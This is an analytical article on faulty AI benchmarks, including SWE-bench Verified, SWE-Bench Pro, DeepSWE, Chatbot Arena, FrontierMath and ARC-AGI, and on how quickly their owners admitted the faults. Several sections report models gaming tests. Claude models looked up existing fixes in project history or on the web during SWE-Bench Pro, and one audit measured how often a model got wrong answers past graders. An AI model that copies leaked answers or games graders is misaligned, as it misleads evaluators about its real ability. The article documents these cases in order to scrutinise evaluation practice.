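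Academic warnings about SWE-bench started within two months. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) cites five papers published between October 2024 and June 2025. Two dealt with memorised solutions, and two others found that answers that passed the grader often behaved differently from the reference solution. These papers gave OpenAI good reason to check its 500 tasks, but they do not prove that those tasks had the same faults, because the papers concerned SWE-bench in general and OpenAI had already discarded many bad tasks.

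In 2025 a user reported another problem on SWE-bench's GitHub page. The copy of each project that the model worked on could contain a record of later changes, including the fix. On Hacker News, a programmers' forum, a member of the SWE-bench team called this "simply a classic bug" and said the team had patched it. A colleague added that it had surfaced late because it seemed to affect only recent models. GitHub numbers complaints and proposed repairs in a single sequence. The complaint was number 465 and the repair was number 471, so the team probably started work quickly. That November, SWE-bench (2025) described a further check, a script that looked for submissions that copied the reference solutions exactly.

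In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), dated 23 February, the company gave up on the test and asked other developers to do the same. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a second team checked any fault they found. They judged 59.4% of the tasks, or 82, to be seriously flawed:

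- In 49 tasks, the unit tests insisted on one way of writing the fix, such as a function name that the task never mentioned.
- In 26, they checked for features that the task description left out.
- The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with. If the other 362 tasks were sound, 16.4% of the whole test was faulty, which is easier to reconcile with Epoch AI's judgement. A model that solved every sound task and failed every faulty one would score 83.6%. The best score was already 80.9%, so further gains would have been weak evidence of greater ability.

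OpenAI also tested its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for contamination. It gave GPT-5 the reference solutions and up to 15 turns of conversation with each model to find out what that model remembered. A judge model rated the replies, and a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the reference solution, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. OpenAI published examples but no count, so the results show contamination in all three models but not how many points it added to their scores.

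OpenAI competes with the other two companies, but it reported its own model's contamination alongside theirs. It sold no evaluations that depended on the test, so its slowness had some cause other than lost test income. It may also have known about the faults for some time. It used o3, which it had announced in December 2024 and had since replaced, to choose the 138 tasks, so the audit could have begun long before OpenAI published it.

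Two weeks later, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) added evidence that the unit tests were also too lenient. Project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the answers that passed, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. METR, which does not sell coding tests, cautioned that the models had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would. Because the unit tests rejected good fixes and accepted poor ones, a score on SWE-bench Verified could be too low or too high.

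SWE-bench Verified remained in use after OpenAI's notice. Eight months later, *TestJack* (2026), a study of faulty grading in coding tests, still described it as "the de facto standard for agentic coding evaluation".

### Early warnings about SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI, which mainly sells training data, released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025 as a harder successor. It has 1,865 tasks, of which 731 are public, 276 come from start-ups' private code and 858 are held out. The best models scored about 23% on the public tasks at launch, compared with over 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

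Scale AI took the public tasks from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to share it on the same terms. It hoped the licences would deter developers from training on the tasks, and advertised the public set as "contamination-resistant by design". But that month, one of the test's creators called the licence "a best attempt at decontamination" on Hacker News and said that only the private tasks offered real decontamination. A licence also does not stop a model from looking up a fix during the test.

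Before the end of 2025, a user complained on Scale AI's GitHub page that SWE-Bench Pro leaked information through project history, as SWE-bench had. The project's page there carried a short list of corrections. In January 2026 Scale AI fixed some tasks that took too long to grade. In February it removed unit tests that it had included by mistake or that were out of date, such as ones that worked only in 2025. The company disclosed these small faults, but none of the listed corrections dealt with the leak.

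When OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro that February, it acknowledged that this test also had some contamination, though less than SWE-bench Verified. No model had reproduced a complete reference solution word for word. By April the Center for AI Safety was distributing its own copy of the test with the project history sealed off and access to GitHub blocked. Specialists evidently knew about the leak by then and could protect their own results, but people who only read the leaderboard had no such protection.

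### Datacurve's audit of a competitor

The first widely reported audit came from Datacurve, a company that sells training data for programming. On 26 May 2026 it launched its own coding test, DeepSWE, and criticized SWE-Bench Pro's grader. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each test and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times. A language model then judged the answers, and Datacurve compared the model's verdicts with the grader's.

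The grader accepted an answer that the judge marked wrong in 8.5% of cases on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.3% on DeepSWE. It rejected an answer that the judge marked right in 24% of cases on SWE-Bench Pro and 1.1% on DeepSWE. In all, the two disagreed on about 32% of SWE-Bench Pro answers.

These are rates of disagreement, not of test error, because the judge could also have been wrong. *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026), a published talk by a Datacurve engineer, comes with a note that the company's later technical report made this distinction. The sample was also smaller than the roughly 900 answers per test suggest, because they came from only 30 tasks and a bad unit test can spoil every answer to its task. If ten of the 30 tasks had been faulty, the 95% confidence interval for the share of faulty tasks in the whole test would have run from about 19% to 51%.

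Datacurve also found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 copied the fix from the project history in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed. Copied fixes made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. Gemini models copied the fix about 1% of the time, and the GPT models never did. In the talk, Shi said the two Claude models tried this 25% and 18% of the time, which is a larger claim than saying that copied fixes made up those shares of their passes.

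Datacurve benefited from launching DeepSWE. Shi reports that DeepSWE replaced a set of SWE-Bench Pro tasks in Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, and according to the tracking site LLM Reference, Anthropic and Moonshot both published DeepSWE scores for new models that autumn. Datacurve's interest in promoting DeepSWE was a good reason to distrust its audit at first, but later audits by OpenAI and Scale AI, which had no such interest, confirmed the main complaint.

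### An audit of the auditor

Datacurve had published its tasks, graders and reference solutions, so anyone could check them, and June Kim did so within five days. *Auditing DeepSWE* (Kim, 2026), published on a personal website, describes running each reference solution through its own grader. This check needed no AI model and cost less than a dollar.

All 113 reference solutions failed at first. Kim suspected the test computer, found that it lacked a software component, and ran them all again. This time four failed, and they failed again when Kim ran each one separately. Kim could not tell whether the tasks were broken, the unit tests were unreliable, or outside software had changed since Datacurve built the test. But any model that wrote the same fix would also have failed.

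Datacurve's own audit could easily have missed these four tasks, since a random sample of 30 from 113 has a 29% chance of containing none of them. Kim also questioned the company's claims that its standard set-up put no model at a disadvantage and that all the tasks were original. The first claim rested on ten tasks with a single run each. For the second, Kim found no sign of copying in the one task checked, and asked Datacurve to publish a check of all 113.

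Datacurve had released a new version by 14 June. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports that the company corrected for changes in outside software and removed unreliable unit tests, two of the three causes Kim had suggested. Datacurve also moved grading to a separate, clean environment and searched the original projects for work resembling its tasks, but found none. The order of the top models stayed the same and most scores moved by only a few points, but Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%, which would have mattered to a buyer comparing cheaper models.

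### Answers that models looked up

Cursor, which sells a coding tool and develops its own models, published the next study on 25 June. Jain explains in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Cursor had an AI auditor read all 731 of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at SWE-Bench Pro without being told which had passed. The auditor concluded that the model had found the existing fix in 63% of its successful attempts. Most of these fixes came from the public web and the rest from project history.

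Cursor then sealed the history, restricted internet access and ran the test again:

| Model | Open access | Restricted access | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5, Cursor's own | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |

The 63% figure exaggerates the damage. Opus 4.8 passed about 637 tasks with open access, and looked up the fix for about 400 of them. If it could have solved none of those 400 itself, its score would have fallen to about 32%. It fell only to 73%, a loss of about 103 tasks, so the model could apparently have solved most of the 400 without help.

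An older model, Opus 4.6, lost less than one point on the same test, and GPT models generally lost less than the newer Claude models. The leak therefore inflated scores and distorted comparisons between models. Jain notes that Cursor used copies of the tasks from before the SWE-bench team's repair, so the history leak may have been smaller for people with newer copies. The repair would not affect answers found on the web.

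Cursor stood to gain if SWE-Bench Pro lost credibility, because it recommended tests built on private code and gave its own CursorBench as an example. But it also reported that its own model lost more points than any other in the study, and publishing a result against its own interest makes the rest of the study more believable.

### OpenAI retracts its recommendation

On 8 July OpenAI withdrew the endorsement it had given SWE-Bench Pro four and a half months earlier. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI then reviewed those tasks twice. In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision, which classed 200 as broken. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and together classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.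 It reviewed the remaining 445 less closely, so it could have missed faults there.

Some of the broken tasks were too easy to pass. The best model had scored 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so that model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 105. Weak unit tests would explain some of these passes. Models may also have remembered the fix or looked it up. So subtracting 30% from a published score would not correct it, nor would treating 70% as the highest score a model could legitimately get.

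OpenAI again had no income from the test to protect, though it had to admit that its own advice had been wrong. It also had a product to promote. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the audit came out alongside a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but there is no evidence that OpenAI timed the audit to help the launch.

### Scale AI's reply

Scale AI had a newer set of coding tests, SWE Atlas, well before OpenAI's retraction. Its research arm announced the last part of SWE Atlas on 7 May and promoted its tasks as twice the size of those in SWE-Bench Pro, according to posts collected by backlist. Scale AI still kept SWE-Bench Pro, which counts against the argument that vendors readily retire an old test when they have a replacement. In September an outside group published a corrected version, SWE-Bench Pro Verified.

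Scale AI answered in detail on 20 October 2026, when Dan and colleagues presented version 2, which the company had developed with the AI start-up Reflection AI. They had repaired or retired 480 of the 731 public tasks. Version 2 has 642 tasks, which implies that they retired 89 and repaired 391. AI agents searched for defects, and 23 contracted engineers decided what to do about them. When an engineer rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer had to solve the task from the new text alone.

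The four estimates of SWE-Bench Pro's faults measure different things:

| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Datacurve, May | Answers on which the grader and a model judge disagreed | About 32% |
| OpenAI's pipeline, July | Tasks classed as broken | 27.4% |
| OpenAI's engineers, July | Tasks classed as broken | 34.1% |
| Scale AI, October | Tasks repaired or retired | 65.7% |

Scale AI's figure is the highest, but a repaired task was not necessarily broken, since an engineer may only have clarified a sentence. Even so, the figure shows that the outside critics had not exaggerated how much work was needed. The engineers spent 404 hours on the work, about ten weeks full-time for one person, not counting the cost of running the AI agents or the researchers' own time. A company with Scale AI's revenue could have afforded the work much earlier.

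Dan and colleagues disclose the faults frankly, citing OpenAI's audit and both complaints on GitHub and counting the affected tasks. But they mainly present the faults as having come to light because AI agents improved. That explanation fits the leaks, which weaker models seldom exploited. It fits less well where a hidden unit test required something the instructions had never mentioned, because such a task was already faulty at release. In one group of 27 tasks with rewritten instructions, every system tested on the old version had failed the same 18. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18.

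The repair also showed that scores on the public test could barely rise further. The best system solves 99.4% of the tasks in version 2 and fails four. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that small differences between the leaders no longer reflect ability, and that even a harder set of 51 tasks does not separate the top four. They recommend the test for comparing cheaper models, which score between 87.2% and 97.5%. They also concede that models may have memorised the fixes, which were public before developers trained the models. Blocking the network during a test cannot prevent that.

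Scale AI admitted the faults in the paper but did not tell customers who relied on its leaderboard. On 22 October, two days after the paper appeared, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* still listed scores for the original 731 tasks, with a best result of 61.5%. It still used the phrase "contamination-resistant by design" and mentioned neither the audits nor version 2. The effect on customers was much the same as concealment, though neglect is more likely, because the text also put top models' scores at around 23%, contradicting the table on the same page.

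### Faults that survived the repairs

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), which lists no employer, tested how easily an AI model could get wrong answers past the graders. With one attempt per task, the model succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from version 2 of SWE-Bench Pro and on 9 of 112 DeepSWE tasks. Scale AI's way of repairing tasks may help explain the higher figure for SWE-Bench Pro. Dan and colleagues advise vendors to correct a task's instructions and leave its unit tests alone, so that the benchmark keeps measuring the same thing. This stops graders from rejecting good answers that follow the instructions, but it doesn't fix unit tests that are too lenient.

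These figures depend on the attacker. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Rajan's success rate rose from 22.4% to 57.8% with a stronger model as the attacker. Rajan also gave that attacker the unit tests, which a model taking the test normally cannot see. Ordinary models rarely produce wrong answers that pass the tests on DeepSWE. An AI reviewer checked 1,344 passing answers from its leaderboard and judged only 12 to be wrong.

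### How long the owners took

The table measures each delay from the first dated public evidence to the owner's first substantial account of the fault.

| Test and fault | Release | First public evidence | Owner's account | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: faulty grading and memorised answers | August 2024 | October 2024, academic paper on SWE-bench | February 2026, OpenAI | 16 months |
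| SWE-Bench Pro: fixes leaked through project history | September 2025 | Late 2025, user's complaint on GitHub | October 2026, Scale AI | 10 to 13 months |
| SWE-Bench Pro: faulty grading | September 2025 | May 2026, Datacurve | October 2026, Scale AI | 5 months |
| DeepSWE: reference solutions that fail | May 2026 | May 2026, Kim | June 2026, Datacurve | 2 weeks |

The first delay falls to eight months if counted from the last of the five academic papers, dated June 2025. The third delay is also debatable. Scale AI announced the removal of some bad unit tests in February 2026, three months before Datacurve's audit, so it reported that particular problem first. Scale AI may also have fixed the history leak before describing the fix, in which case users of the newest copy were protected sooner than the table suggests.

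The leak through project history allows the closest comparison between a company and an academic team, because tests from both had the same kind of fault. The SWE-bench team publicly acknowledged it and seems to have started repairing it promptly. Scale AI published its full account at least ten months after the complaint. This fits the view that commercial vendors are slower to admit failure, but it is only one pair of cases.

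The other delays don't fit that view well. OpenAI earned nothing from SWE-bench Verified and took longer than Scale AI. Datacurve, which sells the same kind of product as Scale AI, responded within two weeks. It had far less to repair, and it had just publicly claimed that its graders were better than a competitor's. Leaving four failed reference solutions in place would have been embarrassing. Its files were also open, and anyone could check them for a dollar. SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were open too, but its 858 held-out tasks and 276 private tasks are not, and the outside audits covered only the public set.

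## Who reported the failures of chat, mathematics and knowledge tests

Outsiders were usually the first to report problems with the SWE-bench tests. The record is more mixed for four other tests, whose owners had different sources of income. Researchers led by a company that competes on Chatbot Arena exposed the test's faults, and Arena disputed most of their claims. A developer of scientific AI agents found wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam. Epoch AI and ARC Prize announced most of the problems with their own tests, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI, although OpenAI had noticed FrontierMath's errors before Epoch AI announced them.

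### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

In October 2024 the AI company Cohere submitted a model called Aya Expanse to Arena, then known as Chatbot Arena. Its researchers noticed that voters saw the model less often than models from larger developers. They asked Arena's organisers about this in November and learned that some developers were privately testing several versions of a model at once. In December Arena published a policy committing it to show models at a consistent rate. Cohere's researchers still saw differences and began a full study with academics from Princeton, Stanford and other institutions.

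Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of about two million Arena battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To count unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 battles from Arena's site over three months, and found 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google. Another 16 from Meta were on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. None of the private variants came from a university laboratory.

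A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits partly from luck. Each rating is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so some variants score above their true level, and the top scorer is probably one of them. If a developer submits 27 identical variants and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the best rating will be about 20 points too high on average.

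If the variants differ, the developer also learns which one Arena's voters like best. That part of the gain remains when more people vote. Whether it is a problem depends on how closely the voters' taste matches what other users care about.

Singh and colleagues tested both cases on the real leaderboard in March 2025. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Based on the published margins of error, the first gap is about 1.1 standard errors and the second about 2.2, so chance easily explains the first but is a less likely explanation for the second.

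The paper's simulation of the gain is much weaker evidence. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. The two figures cannot come from the same simulation, because testing more variants can only raise the expected best score.

Private testing also gives developers data, because a developer can keep any prompt that voters send to a model it hosts. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka.

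The researchers trained versions of a model on different mixtures of data to test whether Arena data helped. Raising its share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. The experiment suggests that developers can train for the kind of prompt that Arena's visitors write, but it doesn't show that any particular developer did so.

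The researchers also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the ratings because the Bradley-Terry method uses shared opponents to compare models that were never paired. The method becomes less reliable if those links are weak or if visitors' prompts have changed since a model was dropped.

Cohere had an interest in the result because its models competed on the leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* says so, and acknowledges that Arena's organisers had built a useful public service under heavy demands on their time. The main count, 27 private variants from Meta, has held up well. It still appears in the abstract of the version accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, though that abstract refers to Meta only as "one provider".

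The best-known example of the problem came in April 2025, shortly before the paper, when Meta advertised its new Llama 4 Maverick model with a high Arena rating that belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked far lower when Arena later added it. Within days of Meta's claim, Arena said publicly that Meta should have made the difference between the versions clearer, but it was slower to accept that its own rules had encouraged this behaviour.

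### Arena's reply

By the time the study appeared, Arena had great influence. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that investors were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores. Arena answered the study point by point. It called several claims incorrect and announced three changes:

- Its policy would state explicitly that every developer may test multiple variants before release.
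- It would mark which models it had retired.
- If a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, Arena would call the released model's score provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

Arena denied having an unstated policy, because it had published rules for unreleased models in March 2024. But its promise to "explicitly state" that developers could test multiple variants suggests that those rules had not been clear on this point. Arena also said that any developer could run private tests when capacity allowed, though that is of little use to a university team that doesn't know about it. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues counted only four from Cohere, all part of their own experiment, but they left out the specialised leaderboards.

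On some points the two sides were measuring different things. Arena objected to a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and said the correct figure was 40.9%. The published paper puts the share of data at 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models whose developers release only the weights, a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

The dispute over identical models is similar. Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error for the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B overlap, so the difference could be chance. But a developer that publishes the better of two scores benefits from that chance. Arena's stronger argument was that the effect of selection is small. It estimated that selection adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain fades as new people vote. Arena was also right that ArenaHard, which uses 500 fixed questions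 and an AI grader, is not the leaderboard itself.

Arena did not regard the remaining gain as a fault. It argued that if private tests help a developer find and release the variant that people prefer, both the developer and the public benefit. But *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which cites the study, concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users rather than how well a model performs in long tasks with real consequences. The study's experiments don't establish this, because they never compared voters' preferences with a separate measure of quality.

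The first of Singh and colleagues' five recommendations was to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants. A year later, Arena's policy still let a developer test several variants and release only one, though Arena marked the released model's score as preliminary. Arena therefore addressed the part of the score gain that comes from luck, but kept the private testing that it later turned into a business.

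### Errors in FrontierMath

Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) admitted errors in Epoch AI's mathematics test when they announced it in *FrontierMath*. Mathematicians had reviewed every problem, but a second review of a random sample found mistakes in about one in 20. Epoch AI promised more expert review and larger payments to people who reported errors.

The true error rate was probably much higher. In June 2026, Epoch AI reported errors in 42% of the problems, or 147, of which it repaired 135 and removed 12. The two rates are not strictly comparable because Epoch AI added many problems after the first estimate, but the second reviewers in 2024 probably missed most of the errors in the problems they checked. Checking one of these problems properly can take a specialist hours or days.

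The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that OpenAI noticed more errors than expected in FrontierMath during its own testing. Epoch AI then ran an independent audit, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems, and mathematicians checked each one.

Epoch AI posted its public warning on 11 May 2026, 18 months after launch, while the human review was still under way. It had known of individual faults earlier. In January, it corrected two Tier 4 problems and found that it had misstated one of its public sample problems. Several models had correctly answered the problem as written, but the answer key was for the problem the author had meant to write.

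The errors also made AI models look weaker than they were. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would have scored 58% on the old version, though this is only a rough ceiling because some faults might not have changed the expected answer. Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reports a best score of 50%, by GPT-5.4 Pro, and says that FrontierMath's makers expected saturation within a year or two. Much of the half that GPT-5.4 Pro left unsolved may have been unsolvable.

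OpenAI had a good reason to report these errors, because they lowered its models' scores. A developer has less reason to report a grader that accepts its model's wrong answers. Although FrontierMath was a secret test, OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions, which other developers could not. Epoch AI therefore could not have counted on the errors staying hidden. This makes its disclosure less surprising, but Epoch AI still published an unflattering figure before any outsider did.

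OpenAI's access raised the separate worry that its models might have an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives some evidence against this from an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro. OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, and Epoch AI held back the other 20. Across two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved three of the 28 and five of the 20. If OpenAI had trained the model on the problems it could see, the model should have done better on those. Eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small advantage.

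Epoch AI also published a poor result for xAI, which paid it to test Grok 4 in July 2025. The model scored 2% on Tier 4. Epoch AI disclosed the payment and said it had kept full editorial control. This is good evidence that Epoch AI reports models' scores independently, but weaker evidence of how it handles faults in its own work.

### The saturation of FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 began in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best model scored about 5%. Scores then rose quickly, especially on the corrected version. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 88%, while its predecessor Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% in early 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September. Two of the 43 remaining problems are public and don't count towards the score, so Astra evidently solved 40 of the other 41.

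By 12 September Epoch AI had declared Tier 4 saturated, 14 months after its launch. According to 量子位, it did so because Astra had solved the last problem that no AI model had solved. Between them, different models had now solved every problem at least once, though at different times. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that last problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but that Astra's solution was close to his own.

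OpenAI had already made the same judgement. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said the model "saturates" Tier 4 and quoted Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who called the moment the end of one era and the start of another. When a model exhausts a famous test, both the model's developer and the test's owner gain publicity, so neither has much reason to hide that kind of failure.

Unlike the index from Akhtar and colleagues, Epoch AI's standard for saturation required a solution to every problem and ignored the gaps between models' scores. If the fifth-best model had scored 75%, as GPT-5.5 did on the same version, the index would be about 0.21, in the low band. By that measure, Tier 4 could still have distinguished the leading models, but Epoch AI chose to stop presenting it as a useful ranking.

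In May, six days before the warning about errors, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called the usual recipe for such tests "obsolete". That recipe was to use text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can solve in several hours. The article recommended several alternatives, including Epoch AI's own set of unsolved mathematics problems.

Adamczewski and Bloom published another successor, *FrontierMath Erdős*, at the start of September. It contains 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. Lean cannot accept an invalid proof of the statement it is given, which removes the risk of a wrong answer key, but Adamczewski and Bloom could still have mistranslated a conjecture into Lean. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved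 two of the 68 and the other four models solved none.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built from questions by experts in many subjects. The owners started looking for errors soon after its release in January 2025. They invited the public to report faulty questions through a bug bounty, and by April they had cut the test from about 3,000 questions to 2,500.

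FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, tried its agents on the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and noticed that some of the official answers looked wrong. It then checked the answers using both AI and human experts. In July 2025 it reported that published research directly contradicted about 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers to the text-only questions in those subjects. bohaska (2025) shared the finding on LessWrong later that month in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*.

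FutureHouse blamed the way the test's owners had collected questions. The owners accepted only questions that leading AI models got wrong. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. Such a filter keeps questions with wrong answer keys along with the difficult ones, as also happens when a vendor trims an old test.

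The filter can greatly increase the share of faulty questions. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and the models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 21%. Reviewers doing a quick check afterwards would have to find most of those 50 to make the test reliable.

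The 29% figure doesn't apply to the whole test, which covers many other subjects. A contradicted answer may still be right, because scientific papers also contain mistakes and experts in a new field may disagree. FutureHouse also had some interest in the outcome, since its agents would look better if the answer key was wrong where they disagreed with it. But it published a smaller set of questions that it had checked, which other people could use and criticise.

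The owners reported slightly lower figures. In a health-focused subset, experts disagreed with the official answer for 18% of questions. The rate rose to 25% when the owners relied on one expert per question, which was closer to FutureHouse's approach. FutureHouse had examined a slightly different set of questions, but the owners had confirmed that the problem was serious and that its size depended partly on how they resolved disagreements between experts.

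By October 2026, about 15 months after FutureHouse's audit, the owners had issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. The reduction from 2,500 questions does not measure the error rate, because owners can also drop questions that have become too easy or that experts cannot agree on.

Scale AI sells expert-written data, so wrong answers in its best-known test could have worried its customers. That concern might explain a slow repair, but so might the cost of finding experts in dozens of narrow subjects. The test's owners did not deny the problem, and their bug bounty came before the outside audit.

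### Overfitting in the first two versions of ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to test whether a model can work out a new rule from a few examples. A model overfits the test if it becomes good at these puzzles without becoming better at new problems in general. ARC Prize raised this concern about the first version, which had used the same 100 secret puzzles in several competitions. Entrants had received about 10,000 scores on those puzzles, and each score revealed a little about which methods worked, even though nobody outside could read the puzzles.

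ARC Prize gave a further warning about the second version in *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). The paper reported on a competition with 1,455 teams, in which the best entry scored 24% on the private puzzles. It warned that leading AI models depended on knowledge from training, which created new forms of contamination. In one test, a Gemini model correctly matched numbers to the colours used in ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model had evidently seen many such puzzles in training. This is an example of distributional contamination, because the model could benefit from those puzzles without having seen the private ones.

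Later results fit that concern. ARC Prize's posts *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new Claude model scored up to 92.5% on the first version and 72% on the second, but only about 1.5% on the new third version. The third version is a different kind of test, made up of small games with no instructions, so overfitting alone cannot explain the drop. The posts also disclosed that GPT and Gemini models had responded differently from other models to ARC Prize's original prompt, which ARC Prize had since changed.

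ARC Prize published the warning about the second version less than a year after releasing that version, while it was preparing the third. Criticising the old puzzles therefore also helped to explain why donors should pay for new ones. But few test owners have described in such detail how models might be getting high scores for the wrong reason.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). By September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that presents each game to the model and passes on its moves.

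In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model has to write notes on whatever it wants to remember from one move to the next. Every developer's model plays under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory features. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can go on using its earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six settings of how much the model reasons before it acts:

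| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra's weakest and strongest settings scored almost the same. The two ends of the range were 45 points apart with the Standard harness, though Astra oddly did better with no reasoning than with a little. ARC-AGI-3 was therefore saturated for Astra only with the adapter. The games were the same in both set-ups, so most of the difference must come from how Astra stores what it has learned.

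Either score is defensible. A company that plans to use Astra will normally have OpenAI's memory features, so 99.9% is the better guide to what it is buying. The Standard score is better for comparing Astra with another developer's model, and ARC Prize argues that a truly general AI should succeed without special help. But someone who saw only the 99.9% would conclude that the test had been solved, while someone who saw only the Standard score would conclude that more than a third of it remained.

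OpenAI opened its launch announcement with the 99.9% score and wrote that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize put both scores at the top of its article and has promised to report both kinds of score from now on, with clear labels. It published them at about the same time as the launch, so readers didn't have to wait for an outsider to discover the gap between them.

ARC Prize also admitted that it had wrongly predicted that AI models would need more moves than people even after they could win the games. It had tested about 500 members of the public and taken the median number of moves among those who completed each level. Astra used fewer moves than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

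ARC Prize still called the test "a useful playground" and did not advise anyone to stop using it, although it acknowledged that the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most real work. It said it was exploring questions for the next generation of tests. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize also praised Astra in OpenAI's announcement. As with FrontierMath, the test's defeat brought publicity to both the developer and the test's owner.

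### Does funding predict candour?

The table lists each owner's main income when the fault came to light.

| Test and fault | Owner's main income | Who reported it first | Owner's response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena: private testing and unequal data | No sales yet | Cohere's researchers, privately in November 2024 and publicly in April 2025 | New policy in December 2024, then a rebuttal with three promised changes | 1 month for the first response |
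| FrontierMath: faulty problems | OpenAI's commission, grants | OpenAI to Epoch AI, then Epoch AI to the public | Warning in May 2026, corrected version in June | 18 months from release; the date of OpenAI's discovery is not public |
| FrontierMath Tier 4: saturation | OpenAI's commission, grants | OpenAI, September 2026 | Declared the tier saturated | Days |
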